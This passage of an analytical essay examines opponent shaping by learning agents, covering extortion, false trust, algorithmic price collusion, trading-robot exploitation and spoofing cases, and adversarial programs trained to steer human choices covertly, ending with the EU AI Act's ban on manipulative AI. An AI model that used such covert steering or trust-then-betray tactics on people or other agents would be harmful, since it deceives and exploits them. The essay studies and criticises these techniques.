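Another reason to be uneasy about cooperation that grows out of mutual extortion is that two shapers may treat each other fairly only because neither can get away with exploiting the other. DUOS cooperates almost constantly with its own copies. But Lee and colleagues found that DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds against a naive learner that nearly always cooperated. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained in mixed groups likewise cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners, so their fairness depended on how well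 the partner could shape them in return.

A defender can reply that deterrence often works this way. Neighbouring countries may keep the peace partly because each could retaliate, and companies may honour a contract partly because each could sue. Few people would call the peace or the contract corrupt for that reason. Tit-for-tat depends on deterrence too, since a player that could never defect would give a selfish partner no reason to cooperate.

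This reply justifies being able to withhold cooperation, but not taking more from partners who can't resist. A tit-for-tat player gives a naive learner the same payoff of −1 that it gives an equal. Agents that cooperate with equals but extort naive learners have the same ability to retaliate, and they use it to impose worse terms on them. Cooperation between two such agents seems acceptable in itself, because each gets as much as it gives. Any complaint would come from the owners of the naive learners that these agents also extort.

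Those owners could also be harmed while the agents learn. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, shapers had to practise on naive learners before they could cooperate with each other. This does no harm in a simulation, where nobody relies on the practice partners. If shapers learned the same way in a real market, they would practise extortion on other people's programs. Weis and colleagues' design suggests a way to avoid this, because random fixed strategies, which are easy to simulate, were enough to start the shapers towards cooperation.

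Deterrence also works only if at least one side eventually gives way or both settle on shared terms. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against naive learners, both went straight in Chicken. DUOS didn't yield to either, so its games against them mostly ended in crashes. The ability to shape others had made these agents more dangerous to each other. Practice against opponents that resist seems to matter as much as the ability itself.

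### When outsiders pay

Cooperation between two players can be bad for everyone else. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the players are two suspects who cooperate by keeping quiet, and the prosecutor might prefer that they confess.

Pricing is a more practical example. In the price-setting market described earlier, production is free, and each firm sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Suppose each can charge either 4, the price they reach by competing, or 6, the price that maximises their combined profit. The last column shows how much worse off buyers are than when both firms charge 4:

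| | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Loss to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both charge 4** | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| **Seller 1 charges 6, seller 2 charges 4** | 24 | 40 | 12 |
| **Both charge 6** | 36 | 36 | 28 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 6 counts as cooperating. Seller 1 could shape a naive rival by matching its last price, so that the rival loses money now by raising its price but earns more in the next round. Each would end up with 36, so the rival would get an equal share and do better than the competitive baseline. Its owner would probably be pleased to learn how it happened. But buyers would lose 28, three and a half times what the two sellers gained together, mostly because they would pay 2 more for each of the 12 units they still buy.

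The argument from good outcomes leaves out this loss because it covers only outcomes for the learner. The buyers can complain that the sellers' cooperation has deprived them of competition without claiming that anyone manipulated them, since they see the true price and decide whether to pay it. Shaping can therefore be harmless, or even generous, to the learner and still be wrong because of its effect on others.

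Pricing programs can arrive at high prices without anyone planning it. Hartline reviews an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms that remembered one previous round learned a tit-for-tat pattern that kept prices high. Reading the algorithms' source code would not have revealed any intent to collude.

Intent can be just as hard to detect when a seller does have a plan. A seller may commit to a high price to draw its rivals' prices up, like the price leader described earlier. Hartline points out that this deliberate price leader looks the same as a seller who posts a high price without understanding whether it is a good idea. The difference between the two would matter a great deal under several accounts of manipulation, but a regulator who sees only prices cannot tell them apart.

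Hartline notes that legal theory on collusion focuses on explicit agreements, which shaping doesn't require. An alternative is to judge sellers by the swap regret of their prices, and count a seller as competitive if this regret shrinks to zero. Any seller can meet the standard without help from its rivals, and a regulator can estimate the regret from market data without inspecting anyone's code. The deliberate leader and the ignorant seller would both fail, so the regulator wouldn't have to tell them apart.

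The test can miss high prices if the regulator doesn't know the sellers' costs. In the market above, a price of 6 would be competitive if each unit cost 3 to make, so two sellers with no costs could charge 6 and pass the test by appearing to have a unit cost of 3.

A rule like this would also be too strict for most of the games in this section. Two LOLA agents that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma have high swap regret, because each would have earned 1 more per round by defecting if the other's moves had stayed the same. By the regulator's standard, they are colluding. That is a good reason to stop agents that are setting prices, but not agents that are sharing the work of cleaning a river.

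## Openness and consent

The flatmate who set the man's watch fast couldn't tell him what she had done, because the trick worked only while he trusted the watch. If she had knocked on his door instead, she could have explained herself and he would still have caught his train. This difference suggests testing shaping by asking whether the influence would still work if the learner, or its designer, knew about it.

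The hidden-influence account depends on whether the target actually understands the influence. The disclosure test is slightly different, because a shaper that explains nothing can still pass it if an explanation would have changed nothing.

The test has to include the learner's designer, who can understand an explanation and replace the update rule. A naive learner can do neither, so every plan would pass a test that covered only the learner.

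### Applying the test

The table compares Alice's payoff when Bob doesn't know her plan with her payoff when he knows it and chooses his best reply. Case A is a game of Chicken. If Bob doesn't know about Alice's commitment, he goes straight 1% of the time, as in the equilibrium without commitment.

| Alice's plan | Alice's payoff if Bob doesn't know | Alice's payoff if Bob knows |
|---|---|---|
| A: commitment to going straight | −0.01 | 1 |
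| B: tit-for-tat | −1 | −1 |
| C: extortion, and she would never relent | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| C: extortion, but she would relent if he held out | −0.71 | About −1 in the long run |
| D: false trust | −0.9 | −1.12 |

Alice's commitment in Chicken benefits her because Bob knows about it. If he doesn't, one crash in a hundred rounds cancels everything she gains from the other ninety-nine.

False trust fails the test because Alice's plan wouldn't be worth making if she had to announce it. If Bob knows that she will defect in the last 10 of the 100 rounds, he still gains by cooperating in the first 89, since she reciprocates each of those moves in the next round. He then defects from round 90 onwards, and Alice scores lower than she would have with honest tit-for-tat.

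Extortion can work even when Alice discloses it, because Bob still prefers a payoff of −1.57 to −2 if he understands that her terms are final. M-FOS likewise kept its extortionate payoff against an opponent that saw its next strategy in advance. But if Alice would relent and has to disclose that too, Bob does better by holding out. Full disclosure therefore has to cover both what the shaper is doing now and what would make it change course.

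Some secrecy is legitimate, though. The tram company can publish how often it checks tickets, but if it published which trips it would check, passengers would buy tickets only for those. Poker players can't announce each bluff either, but bluffing still works when everyone knows that the others sometimes do it. It therefore seems fairer to apply the test to a player's general policy than to each move. False trust fails even this more lenient test, because Bob would act on the policy itself if he knew it.

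If shaping would fail once the learner understood it, that is a warning that the shaper relies on the learner's ignorance. But the fact that a plan would still work after being explained is little evidence that its terms are fair, because someone with enough power has no need to hide a plan that others can't resist. A robber, for example, can explain a robbery in full and still carry it out.

### Learners that can see each other's strategies

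*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) studies mutual disclosure. Two learners play a single round of a game, update their strategies and play again. Before moving, each can predict what the other will do against it. Because the other may be making the same kind of prediction, the chain of predictions could go on forever, so each learner has to act without predicting with a probability of at least one in a thousand.

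This setup allows a kind of tit-for-tat within a single round, in which a learner responds to the other learner's predicted move instead of that learner's previous move. In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the other player gets 0.

Two naive learners still ended in mutual defection. Even when Hutter started them close to conditional cooperation, their cooperation began to decay after a few hundred updates. Against a partner that almost always answers cooperation with cooperation, a naive learner gains slightly by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids occasional retaliation. But unconditional cooperation removes the partner's reason to cooperate. LOLA agents took this effect into account and kept cooperating. They did best when each assumed that the other's steps were three times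 their real size, averaging 29.79. An agent that assumed larger steps did not take advantage of one that assumed smaller steps.

Transparency did much less for the players in Chicken. In Hutter's version, both get 30 if they swerve, both lose 30 if they crash, and a player who goes straight while the other swerves gets 40 and leaves the other with 0. With two naive learners, one always went straight and the other always swerved, for an average of 20. The table shows how a LOLA agent that assumed steps of three times the real size did against others:

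| Step size the other agent assumed | First agent's payoff | Other agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the real size | 33.00 | 9.80 |
| 3 times | 21.17 | 21.17 |
| 10 times | 39.39 | 1.00 |

Hutter also tested SOS, a variant of LOLA that limits the shaping term to make learning more stable. In one pairing, the winning SOS agent ignored its opponent and went straight almost every time, like a driver who had thrown the steering wheel out of the window. The opponent could see this and gave way. When either method used a cruder approximation and assumed large steps, each agent expected the other to yield, and both went straight.

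These agents were open about how they would act, but each still predicted the other's updates as if the other were a naive learner. So a learner can be mistaken about how its partner learns even when both are completely open about their strategies.

Another experiment shows why a learner might refuse terms it fully understands. A proposer with $10 offers the responder either an even split or $2, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A naive responder always becomes more willing to accept the unfair split, because $2 is better than nothing, but a LOLA responder sometimes becomes less willing, because refusing gives the proposer a reason to offer an even split. Extortion that works on a naive learner even when disclosed may therefore fail against a learner that can shape the extorter in return.

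### Two traders and a pricing robot

A Norwegian criminal case raised similar questions about a share-trading program run by the broker Timber Hill. The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), describes how two day traders independently found a weakness in the program. The judgment does not name them, but TradeWinds identified them as Peder Veiby and Svend Egil Larsen.

The robot offered to buy shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one, and it earned the difference. For some thinly traded shares, it raised both prices after every purchase from it, however small, and lowered both after every sale to it. The traders first bought a fairly large block of shares, then made a series of small purchases to push up the robot's prices, and finally sold everything back to it. They also did the same in reverse.

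A simplified example shows where the profit came from. Suppose the robot buys at 99 and sells at 101, and moves both prices by 1 after each trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then five lots of 10 shares at prices rising from 102 to 106, for a total of 106,200. The robot now buys at 105. If the trader sells back the 1,050 shares in three equal lots at 105, 104 and 103, they bring in 109,200, for a profit of 3,000.

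The prosecution charged Veiby with 42 instances of this and Larsen with 30, between November 2007 and March 2008. Their gross profits were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner. In October 2010, Oslo District Court convicted both of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. The Court of Appeal acquitted them in October 2011. The Supreme Court rejected the prosecution's appeal on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two.

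Finextra reported the order of the appeals correctly, but the Financial Times article reproduced in AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* leaves out the Court of Appeal and says the Supreme Court upheld the traders' own appeal.

### What the Norwegian judges disagreed about

All five judges agreed that the conduct fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation. The trades were real, and the traders sometimes lost money on them, but Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, held that real trades can still send misleading signals. Unlike ordinary speculators, who try to profit from price swings, these traders made their small purchases to create one.

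The expert witnesses replied that the pattern showed what the trader was doing, because someone who wanted the shares would have bought everything on offer at the lower price before paying more. Webster accepted that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would understand it, but thought that recognizing it took training, partly because nobody could tell that one person was behind all the trades.

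The majority nevertheless acquitted the traders under an unwritten principle that excuses conduct covered by a law's wording if the law was never meant to punish it. Webster had doubts about the result, because the traders clearly intended to move the price and she could find no worthy purpose behind it. In their favour, the experts and others in the market regarded the method as generally accepted, the traders had given no incorrect information, and they were too small to do the market much harm. Their trades had also led Timber Hill to correct an inefficient program. The Supreme Court of Norway (2012) says in its English summary that the traders "did not in effect manipulate, but reacted to an inefficiency in the market". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that their conduct met the legal definition of manipulation.

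Webster also considered what the robot's owner had chosen. A firm might sensibly decide that losing some money to people who adapt to its program costs less than perfecting it. She was reluctant to make it a crime for other investors to adapt.

Judge Tønder, dissenting, thought the traders should have reported the weakness to the financial regulator instead of exploiting it for months. The defence had compared the robot to a bad trader, whom anyone may beat. Tønder replied that a human trader would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the robot would keep making the same mistake until someone at the firm discovered it. He also doubted that "full openness" was an apt description, and pointed out that the price swings had affected another bank's products.

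Both judges have a point about openness. The traders bought openly on a public exchange, told no lies and concealed nothing. But their trading failed the disclosure test, because it depended on Timber Hill not noticing the method and stopped working once the company changed its robot.

The decision also left much unsettled. In *Robotsaken*, the prosecutor's slides on the case, Knudsen (2012) asks whether people may now freely manipulate a market when the other party is a robot, and points to a case-by-case assessment. The law has since changed. *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision by the Norwegian regulator Finanstilsynet, cites European rules that expressly cover some uses of algorithmic trading, such as placing orders that make genuine ones harder to identify.

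### Does it matter that the robot didn't learn?

Timber Hill's robot changed its prices with every trade, but the rule that set them stayed the same however much it lost. The traders therefore influenced its next move without changing its strategy, as a player can with promises or threats.

This weakens the comparison with a learner. A learner that loses money with one strategy will often switch to another, so Tønder's reply about the human trader might apply to it too. An owner who installs such a program has at least given it some protection.

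But this protection may be weak. A naive learner's update rule is as fixed as the robot's pricing rule, and being exploited doesn't make the learner replace it. The owner can't always detect exploitation from the learner's losses, either. In the Up-Down game, the learner ended with no ordinary regret even though the shaper had exploited it for almost half the game. An owner who relies on the learner to correct itself could wait as long as Timber Hill did.

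### Orders meant as decoys

The Norwegian traders bought every share they offered to buy. By contrast, Michael Coscia, a commodities trader in the United States, placed large orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them, a practice called *spoofing*. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud.

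In one example from the trial, Coscia offered to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price. His program then placed much larger orders to buy, at rising prices that stopped just below his own. These made demand look strong, and someone bought his five contracts. The program then placed large orders to sell, which pushed the price back down, and he bought five contracts more cheaply. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times in ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

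The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", which the programmer took to mean that it should provoke a reaction from other algorithms. The program cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone began to fill them. On the Chicago exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of the large ones.

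Coscia's defence resembled the Norwegian traders'. He argued that his orders were real because anyone quick enough could have accepted them, and some people did. The court answered that he was confusing "illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". Even an order that someone could accept is deceptive if the person placing it always means to withdraw it. The court contrasted his case with an earlier one, *United States v. Radley*, in which the defendants were willing to go through with every bid they made.

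Both schemes fail the disclosure test. If the other firms had known that Coscia would cancel his large orders, they would have ignored them, just as Timber Hill stopped reacting to tiny purchases. The schemes differ because Coscia's large orders expressed a willingness to trade that he didn't have. The small purchases in Oslo were misleading about why the traders were buying, but the traders did buy at those prices.

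Case D resembles spoofing in this respect. Alice's early cooperation is real, just as Coscia's orders were, but she uses it to create an expectation that she plans to disappoint. The comparison needs care because an order on an exchange has an agreed meaning, while a cooperative move in a game may not. The court also relied on what other traders could expect. They knew that orders might disappear quickly, but none expected an organised effort to fake a market. Legal *iceberg orders* conceal the size of a large trade by splitting it into small orders, but the trader intends to go through with each one.

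### Does entering the game mean accepting shaping?

Many people in the Norwegian market thought that what the traders did was part of the business. A general defence of shaping can be built on the same idea:

1. Anyone who enters a competitive game accepts strategic play.
2. Shaping is strategic play.
3. So anyone who enters a competitive game accepts shaping.

The first premise is true only within limits. A poker player accepts bluffing but not marked cards, and what a trader accepts depends on the rules and customs of the exchange. A simple learning program can't agree to anything, so its owner must be the one who accepts. The owner can't accept on behalf of outsiders, such as the buyers who pay higher prices when two sellers cooperate.

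The second premise is too broad. Tit-for-tat and building false trust are both shaping, and someone could accept one but not the other. Shaping can also outlast the game, because a learner's changed weights affect its later games with others. An owner who accepted the risk of losing one game hasn't necessarily accepted those later effects.

Even the owner's decision to take part may be unreliable evidence of valid consent. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose Bob's owner sees 90 good rounds with Alice and signs a contract for another year. If Alice cooperated in those rounds only to win the contract, she can't use the owner's signature to excuse what she does next.

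The argument is most convincing for two well-informed firms that know they are rivals and can stop trading whenever they like. It gets weaker as those conditions disappear.

#### Designers who couldn't foresee shaping

A player can accept the risk of being tricked without foreseeing the particular trick. Chess players accept that opponents may surprise them with new openings. Timber Hill specialized in automated trading and could expect rivals to look for patterns in its prices, whether or not it had thought of this one.

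It is harder to say that someone accepted a *kind* of influence that nobody had yet described. A designer who released a naive learner before the first work on opponent shaping might have expected rivals to predict its moves, but probably not to train a program against thousands of copies of it. Once the methods are public and safer algorithms are available, an owner who keeps running the old learner has taken on more of the risk, though less if they bought the program from someone else and cannot inspect it.

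#### Players who can't leave

Staying in a game is weak evidence of acceptance if leaving would mean a large loss. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose Bob's owner could move him to a fair partner, with whom he would get −1 a round, at a loss equal to 0.2 a round. Alice then can't hold him below −1.2 for long, which limits her extortion factor to about 1.4. If he can't leave, she can push him almost to −2.

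This protection works only if the owner notices that something is wrong and knows that better partners exist. Leaving can also be a loss in itself. Some firms that traded against Coscia left the market, and it would be odd to say that the firms that stayed had agreed to his decoys.

A small seller that depends on one online marketplace may have no such choice. The marketplace could announce that its program studies how each seller's program learns and adjusts its fees accordingly. This would pass the disclosure test because the seller, with nowhere else to go, would have to carry on, but its staying would not show that it consented.

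#### Shapers with far greater resources

Both sides can accept a contest even when it is unequal. An amateur who challenges a grandmaster can't complain of losing, because the amateur knows who the opponent is and little depends on the result. The owner of a learner, however, may not know that the other side has practised against millions of simulated learners, and may be risking a livelihood.

The Norwegian majority's reasons also would not all apply if the roles were reversed. Two individuals with internet accounts had beaten a specialist trading firm, and the judges gave weight to how small they were and how little harm they could do. The firm could afford its losses and could rewrite its program. Suppose a large trading firm had studied the simple programs of thousands of small investors and steered each of them into bad trades. Like Veiby and Larsen, it could make every trade in public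 and tell no lies, but it could not claim that it was small, that it could do little harm, or that its targets had treated such losses as a cost of doing business.

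## When the learner is a person

People also change how they play after good and bad results, so other players can steer them. But a person, unlike a naive learner, can suspect a trick, resent unfair terms or give up money to punish whoever offered those terms.

### Practising on a copy

M-FOS needed practice against huge numbers of restarted learners, and people are too slow and expensive for that. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small neural network to predict the choices people made in a simple task, then froze it. A second program, the *adversary*, practised on this network instead of on people, learning by trial and error how to push it towards a chosen behaviour. The researchers then tested the adversary on people recruited online.

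In one task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever their choice paid off. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them, the target. The network had learned from the choices of 484 people. The 157 people who then faced the adversary chose the target 70% of the time.

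The adversary placed the target's rewards where people were likely to find them, and used up the other square's rewards when people were about to choose the target. It rewarded choices of the target steadily at first and then only occasionally, which kept people choosing it and saved rewards for later. If someone tended to alternate, it put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

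These tactics depended on the learner. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning rule, got Q-learners to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained against that network got Q-learners to choose the target only 55% of the time.

In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, and it didn't see how anyone responded. The 139 people who faced it averaged 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary showed more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to slip. This seems closer to catching people off guard than to shaping what they learn.

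### One method, two goals

In both of these tasks, the adversary controlled the rewards or the events, which an ordinary player can't do. In the third, the adversary was just the other player, a trustee. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units worth a cent each and could invest any part of them with the trustee. The researchers tripled the investment, and the trustee chose how much of the tripled amount to return.

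Dezfouli and colleagues trained two trustees against the same imitation investor, which they had built from the play of 232 people. They rewarded one trustee for its own earnings and the other only for keeping the gap between the two players' total earnings small. Then 209 people played against the profit-seeking trustee and 155 played against the equalising one.

The profit-seeking trustee repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the equalising trustee or one that repaid at random. The equalising trustee left a smaller gap in earnings than either of the other two.

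The equalising trustee also used generous early repayments to build trust, because it couldn't equalise earnings when the investment was very small. If an investor puts in 4 of their 20 units, they keep 16 and the trustee receives 12 after the investment is tripled, so any repayment widens the gap. If they invest all 20 and get back half of the resulting 60, each player ends the round with 30.

The profit-seeking trustee's play resembles case D, false trust, but people have more warning than Bob did. Dezfouli and colleagues note that investors may be cautious because they expect a selfish trustee to keep everything at the end.

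The equalising trustee's goal wasn't quite the investor's good, either. If someone invests 5 units and gets nothing back, both players end up with an equal 15, but the investor would have done better to keep all 20. The trustee led people to invest more, which can leave both players better off, but its reward would have been the same at 15 each as at 30 each.

### Steering people since 2020

Later researchers got a similar effect without any model of the person. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry in a competition based on the same two-option task. The researchers guessed that people like regularity, and wrote a program that rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. The pattern broke off whenever someone tried the other option,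 and the program offered that option's rewards mostly when the person was unlikely to collect them.

People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the 2020 adversary. They earned about 25 of the 50 available cents, no more than they could expect from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents, while the rest averaged 24.6.

Models of human choice can still be useful. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) describes the same competition and reports that a schedule built on such a model won. That result seems to cover only schedules fixed in advance, while Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' program reacted to each choice.

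A machine can also steer people by how it responds to them, without controlling their rewards directly. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked people to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible by moving a mouse or a finger. The bar's height also depended on a machine's hidden action. In one of three experiments, each with 20 people, the machine used gradient descent on its own objective, like a naive learner. When it adapted quickly, play settled at the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader.

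In another experiment, the machine repeatedly tried two slightly different ways of reacting to the person and shifted towards the one that gave it a lower cost. Its final cost was statistically indistinguishable from the lowest it could achieve, and the human players were worse off. People responded about as well as they could to the bar they saw, but the machine had changed what counted as a good response. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) tests an algorithm with the opposite result in games of the same kind.

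Detecting such influence may be possible. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed how adversarial rewards change people's choices in the two-option and key-pressing tasks. People's earlier behaviour partly predicted how easily the rewards would steer them, and 36% resisted. The researchers propose fitting a small model to each user's records and flagging unusual drift. This audit might reveal that someone was steering users, but it wouldn't show whether they benefited.

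### Paying to refuse extortion

People resist some kinds of steering even when giving in would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents, mutual defection paid 10, and a lone defector got 50 while the other player got nothing. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning they rewarded cooperation but never aimed to earn more than the student.

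The harshest program was an extortioner with a factor of 3. A student who always cooperated with it could expect about 19 cents a round, and the program would get 37. The students actually averaged about 13 cents, giving up roughly a third of what they could have earned, and the program averaged 19, about half of what it could have earned.

Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the two extortionate programs, compared with 68% against the two generous ones. A third of the students facing extortionate programs refused to cooperate at all in the last ten rounds. When a student cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the harshest program, the student lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9. As a result, both extortionate programs earned less than either generous one.

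The students may not have meant to punish anyone. They may not have had time to work out that cooperating would earn them more, since the programs played partly at random. Hilbe and colleagues think fairness is the better explanation, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives, yet students learned to cooperate with them. More than half of the students also said equality had affected their decisions. But many people copy the other player's last move. The extortioners never cooperated first, so copying alone could have kept cooperation low.

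Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students. They varied the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. Extortion beat generosity only when students played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a computer. In that condition, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one averaged 2.26. Mutual cooperation was worth 3 points a round.

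In that condition, the students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. They averaged about 1.65 points, while students who played the generous program averaged about 2.75. When students didn't know they were playing a computer, the generous program earned more than the extortioner even over 500 rounds.

Telling people they were playing a program made extortion work better. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Refusing may also seem pointless when there is no person whose mind it could change. The students didn't know the program's strategy, though, so the experiment met only part of the disclosure test.

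Extortion between people has had mixed results:

- D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort each other. They succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse.
- In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players punished extortioners at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners didn't relent. Extortion paid only because the researchers had added a €10 bonus.
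- *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave some players more power than others. Powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. Their partners got 16.1 instead of 22.1.

People's willingness to refuse therefore protects them, but less so when the other side is more powerful or has an outside reason to keep going.

### Strategic teaching

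Refusing an extortioner can be an investment if the extortioner learns from it. Experimental economists call this kind of investment *strategic teaching*. A player accepts a lower payoff for a while to change what another player learns, hoping to earn more later.

Suppose Alice and Bob play the earlier stag hunt, where hunting stag together gives each of them 4, hunting hare gives 3 and hunting stag alone gives 0. They have both hunted hare for ten rounds. Bob estimates the chance that Alice will hunt stag from how often she has done so, and he will join her once it reaches 75%. To get there, she has to hunt stag alone for 30 rounds, getting 3 less each round than she would from hare. After that she gets 1 more each round than she would from hare, so she needs another 90 rounds to make up the loss.

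If Bob judged her only by the last four rounds, three rounds of stag would be enough, and she would break even nine rounds later. Teaching is therefore more attractive when the learner forgets quickly and the relationship will last.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) simulates a learner that does something similar in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It tries to raise the two players' total payoff when they are earning about the same, and to reduce the gap when they aren't. If both players are defecting, it starts to cooperate occasionally, at a cost to itself. It then learns to cooperate conditionally, which gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate too.

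Two selfish learners that started from random strategies reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. When one of them used the other rule, most pairs ended up cooperating. A learner using this rule doesn't predict how its partner will learn, so it can teach the partner without planning to.

A teacher can accept losses without being generous. In the game of Chicken, Alice could teach Bob to swerve by accepting a few crashes, and he would be worse off.

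### When steering is teaching

One way to separate teaching from manipulation is to ask whose goal the influence serves, whether the lesson is true, and whether the learner can use it elsewhere. The table applies these questions to several of the examples.

| What happens | Whose goal it serves | Whether the lesson is true | Use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice hunts stag until Bob joins her | Both players' | Yes | With other willing partners |
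| A trustee repays to equalise earnings | The designer's, and often the investor's | Yes, if it keeps sharing | With other fair trustees |
| A trustee repays early, then keeps everything | The trustee's | No | It may make people trust too easily |
| A program hides one square's rewards | The program's designer's | No | Little or none |
| An extortioner rewards giving in | Mostly the extortioner's | Yes, if it never relents | It may invite more extortion |

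Whose goal the influence serves doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. A piano teacher who cares only about the fee can still teach well without manipulating the student. The flatmate who set the man's watch fast manipulated him while trying to help. A conflict of interest gives the learner a reason to check the lesson, but doesn't make it manipulative.

Whether the learner ends up with a true belief is a better guide to whether the shaping is manipulation. The investor learns that the trustee repays, and the profit-seeking trustee's plan works only because the trustee will later stop repaying. People in the two-option task come to believe that one option is more rewarding, although both hold the same number of rewards. Their belief fits the evidence they saw, which the program had arranged.

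Even so, teaching a true lesson isn't always innocent. Extortion can accurately teach Bob that he does better by giving in, and Gorin's would-be liar gave only honest advice.

Whether the learner can use the lesson elsewhere matters mostly because learning lasts. Someone who has met the profit-seeking trustee may trust the next one too much or, after the last round, too little. But a lesson can be fair and still have no wider use. Knowing how often one tram company checks tickets doesn't help in another city, but the company hasn't manipulated anyone by teaching passengers this.

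A person can also listen to an explanation. Alice could tell Bob that she is going to hunt stag and why he should join her. If he would believe her, silently steering him through his rewards is harder to justify. But if he has heard such promises before and no longer trusts them, hunting stag at a loss for 30 rounds may be the only way to convince him.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some of this influence when the learner is a person. Article 5(1)(a), which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes, covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only when the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that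 they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on it, which Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory describes as non-binding. The law firm Freshfields notes that they call for case-by-case assessment and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the guidelines don't cover the prohibitions the EU has since added, which apply from 2 December 2026.

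Covert shaping could meet several parts of the definition. The profit-seeking trustee created an expectation and then disappointed it, and its designers had rewarded it only for profit, so the technique might be deceptive. Whether the technique was *purposefully* deceptive is less clear, for the same reason that it is hard to say whether M-FOS intends anything. The Act's reference to effects helps a regulator show that behaviour was distorted, but the regulator must still show that the technique itself qualifies.

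Distorted behaviour is easier to show in an experiment than on a commercial platform. If people in an experiment choose one of two equally good options 70% of the time because a program is hiding the other's rewards, the program has probably impaired their ability to make an informed choice. On a commercial platform, a regulator would also need evidence of what users would have done without the program, which is the baseline problem described earlier.

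The experiments did little harm. In Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' task, the people who chose less evenly earned about three cents less than the others. The same technique could do serious damage if it steered someone's gambling or retirement savings. Small losses spread across millions of users would be harder to judge.

Even very effective steering would probably escape the ban if it were open extortion, which needn't deceive anyone, or if it were done by a program that isn't an AI system under the Act. The Act generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and the pattern-based program of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues may be such software.

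The ban also protects people, not software. If one company's program shapes another's, the second company may lose a lot of money without anyone having distorted a person's behaviour. The profit-seeking trustee could break the law by seriously harming a human investor, but this ban wouldn't stop it from doing the same to the investor's trading program.
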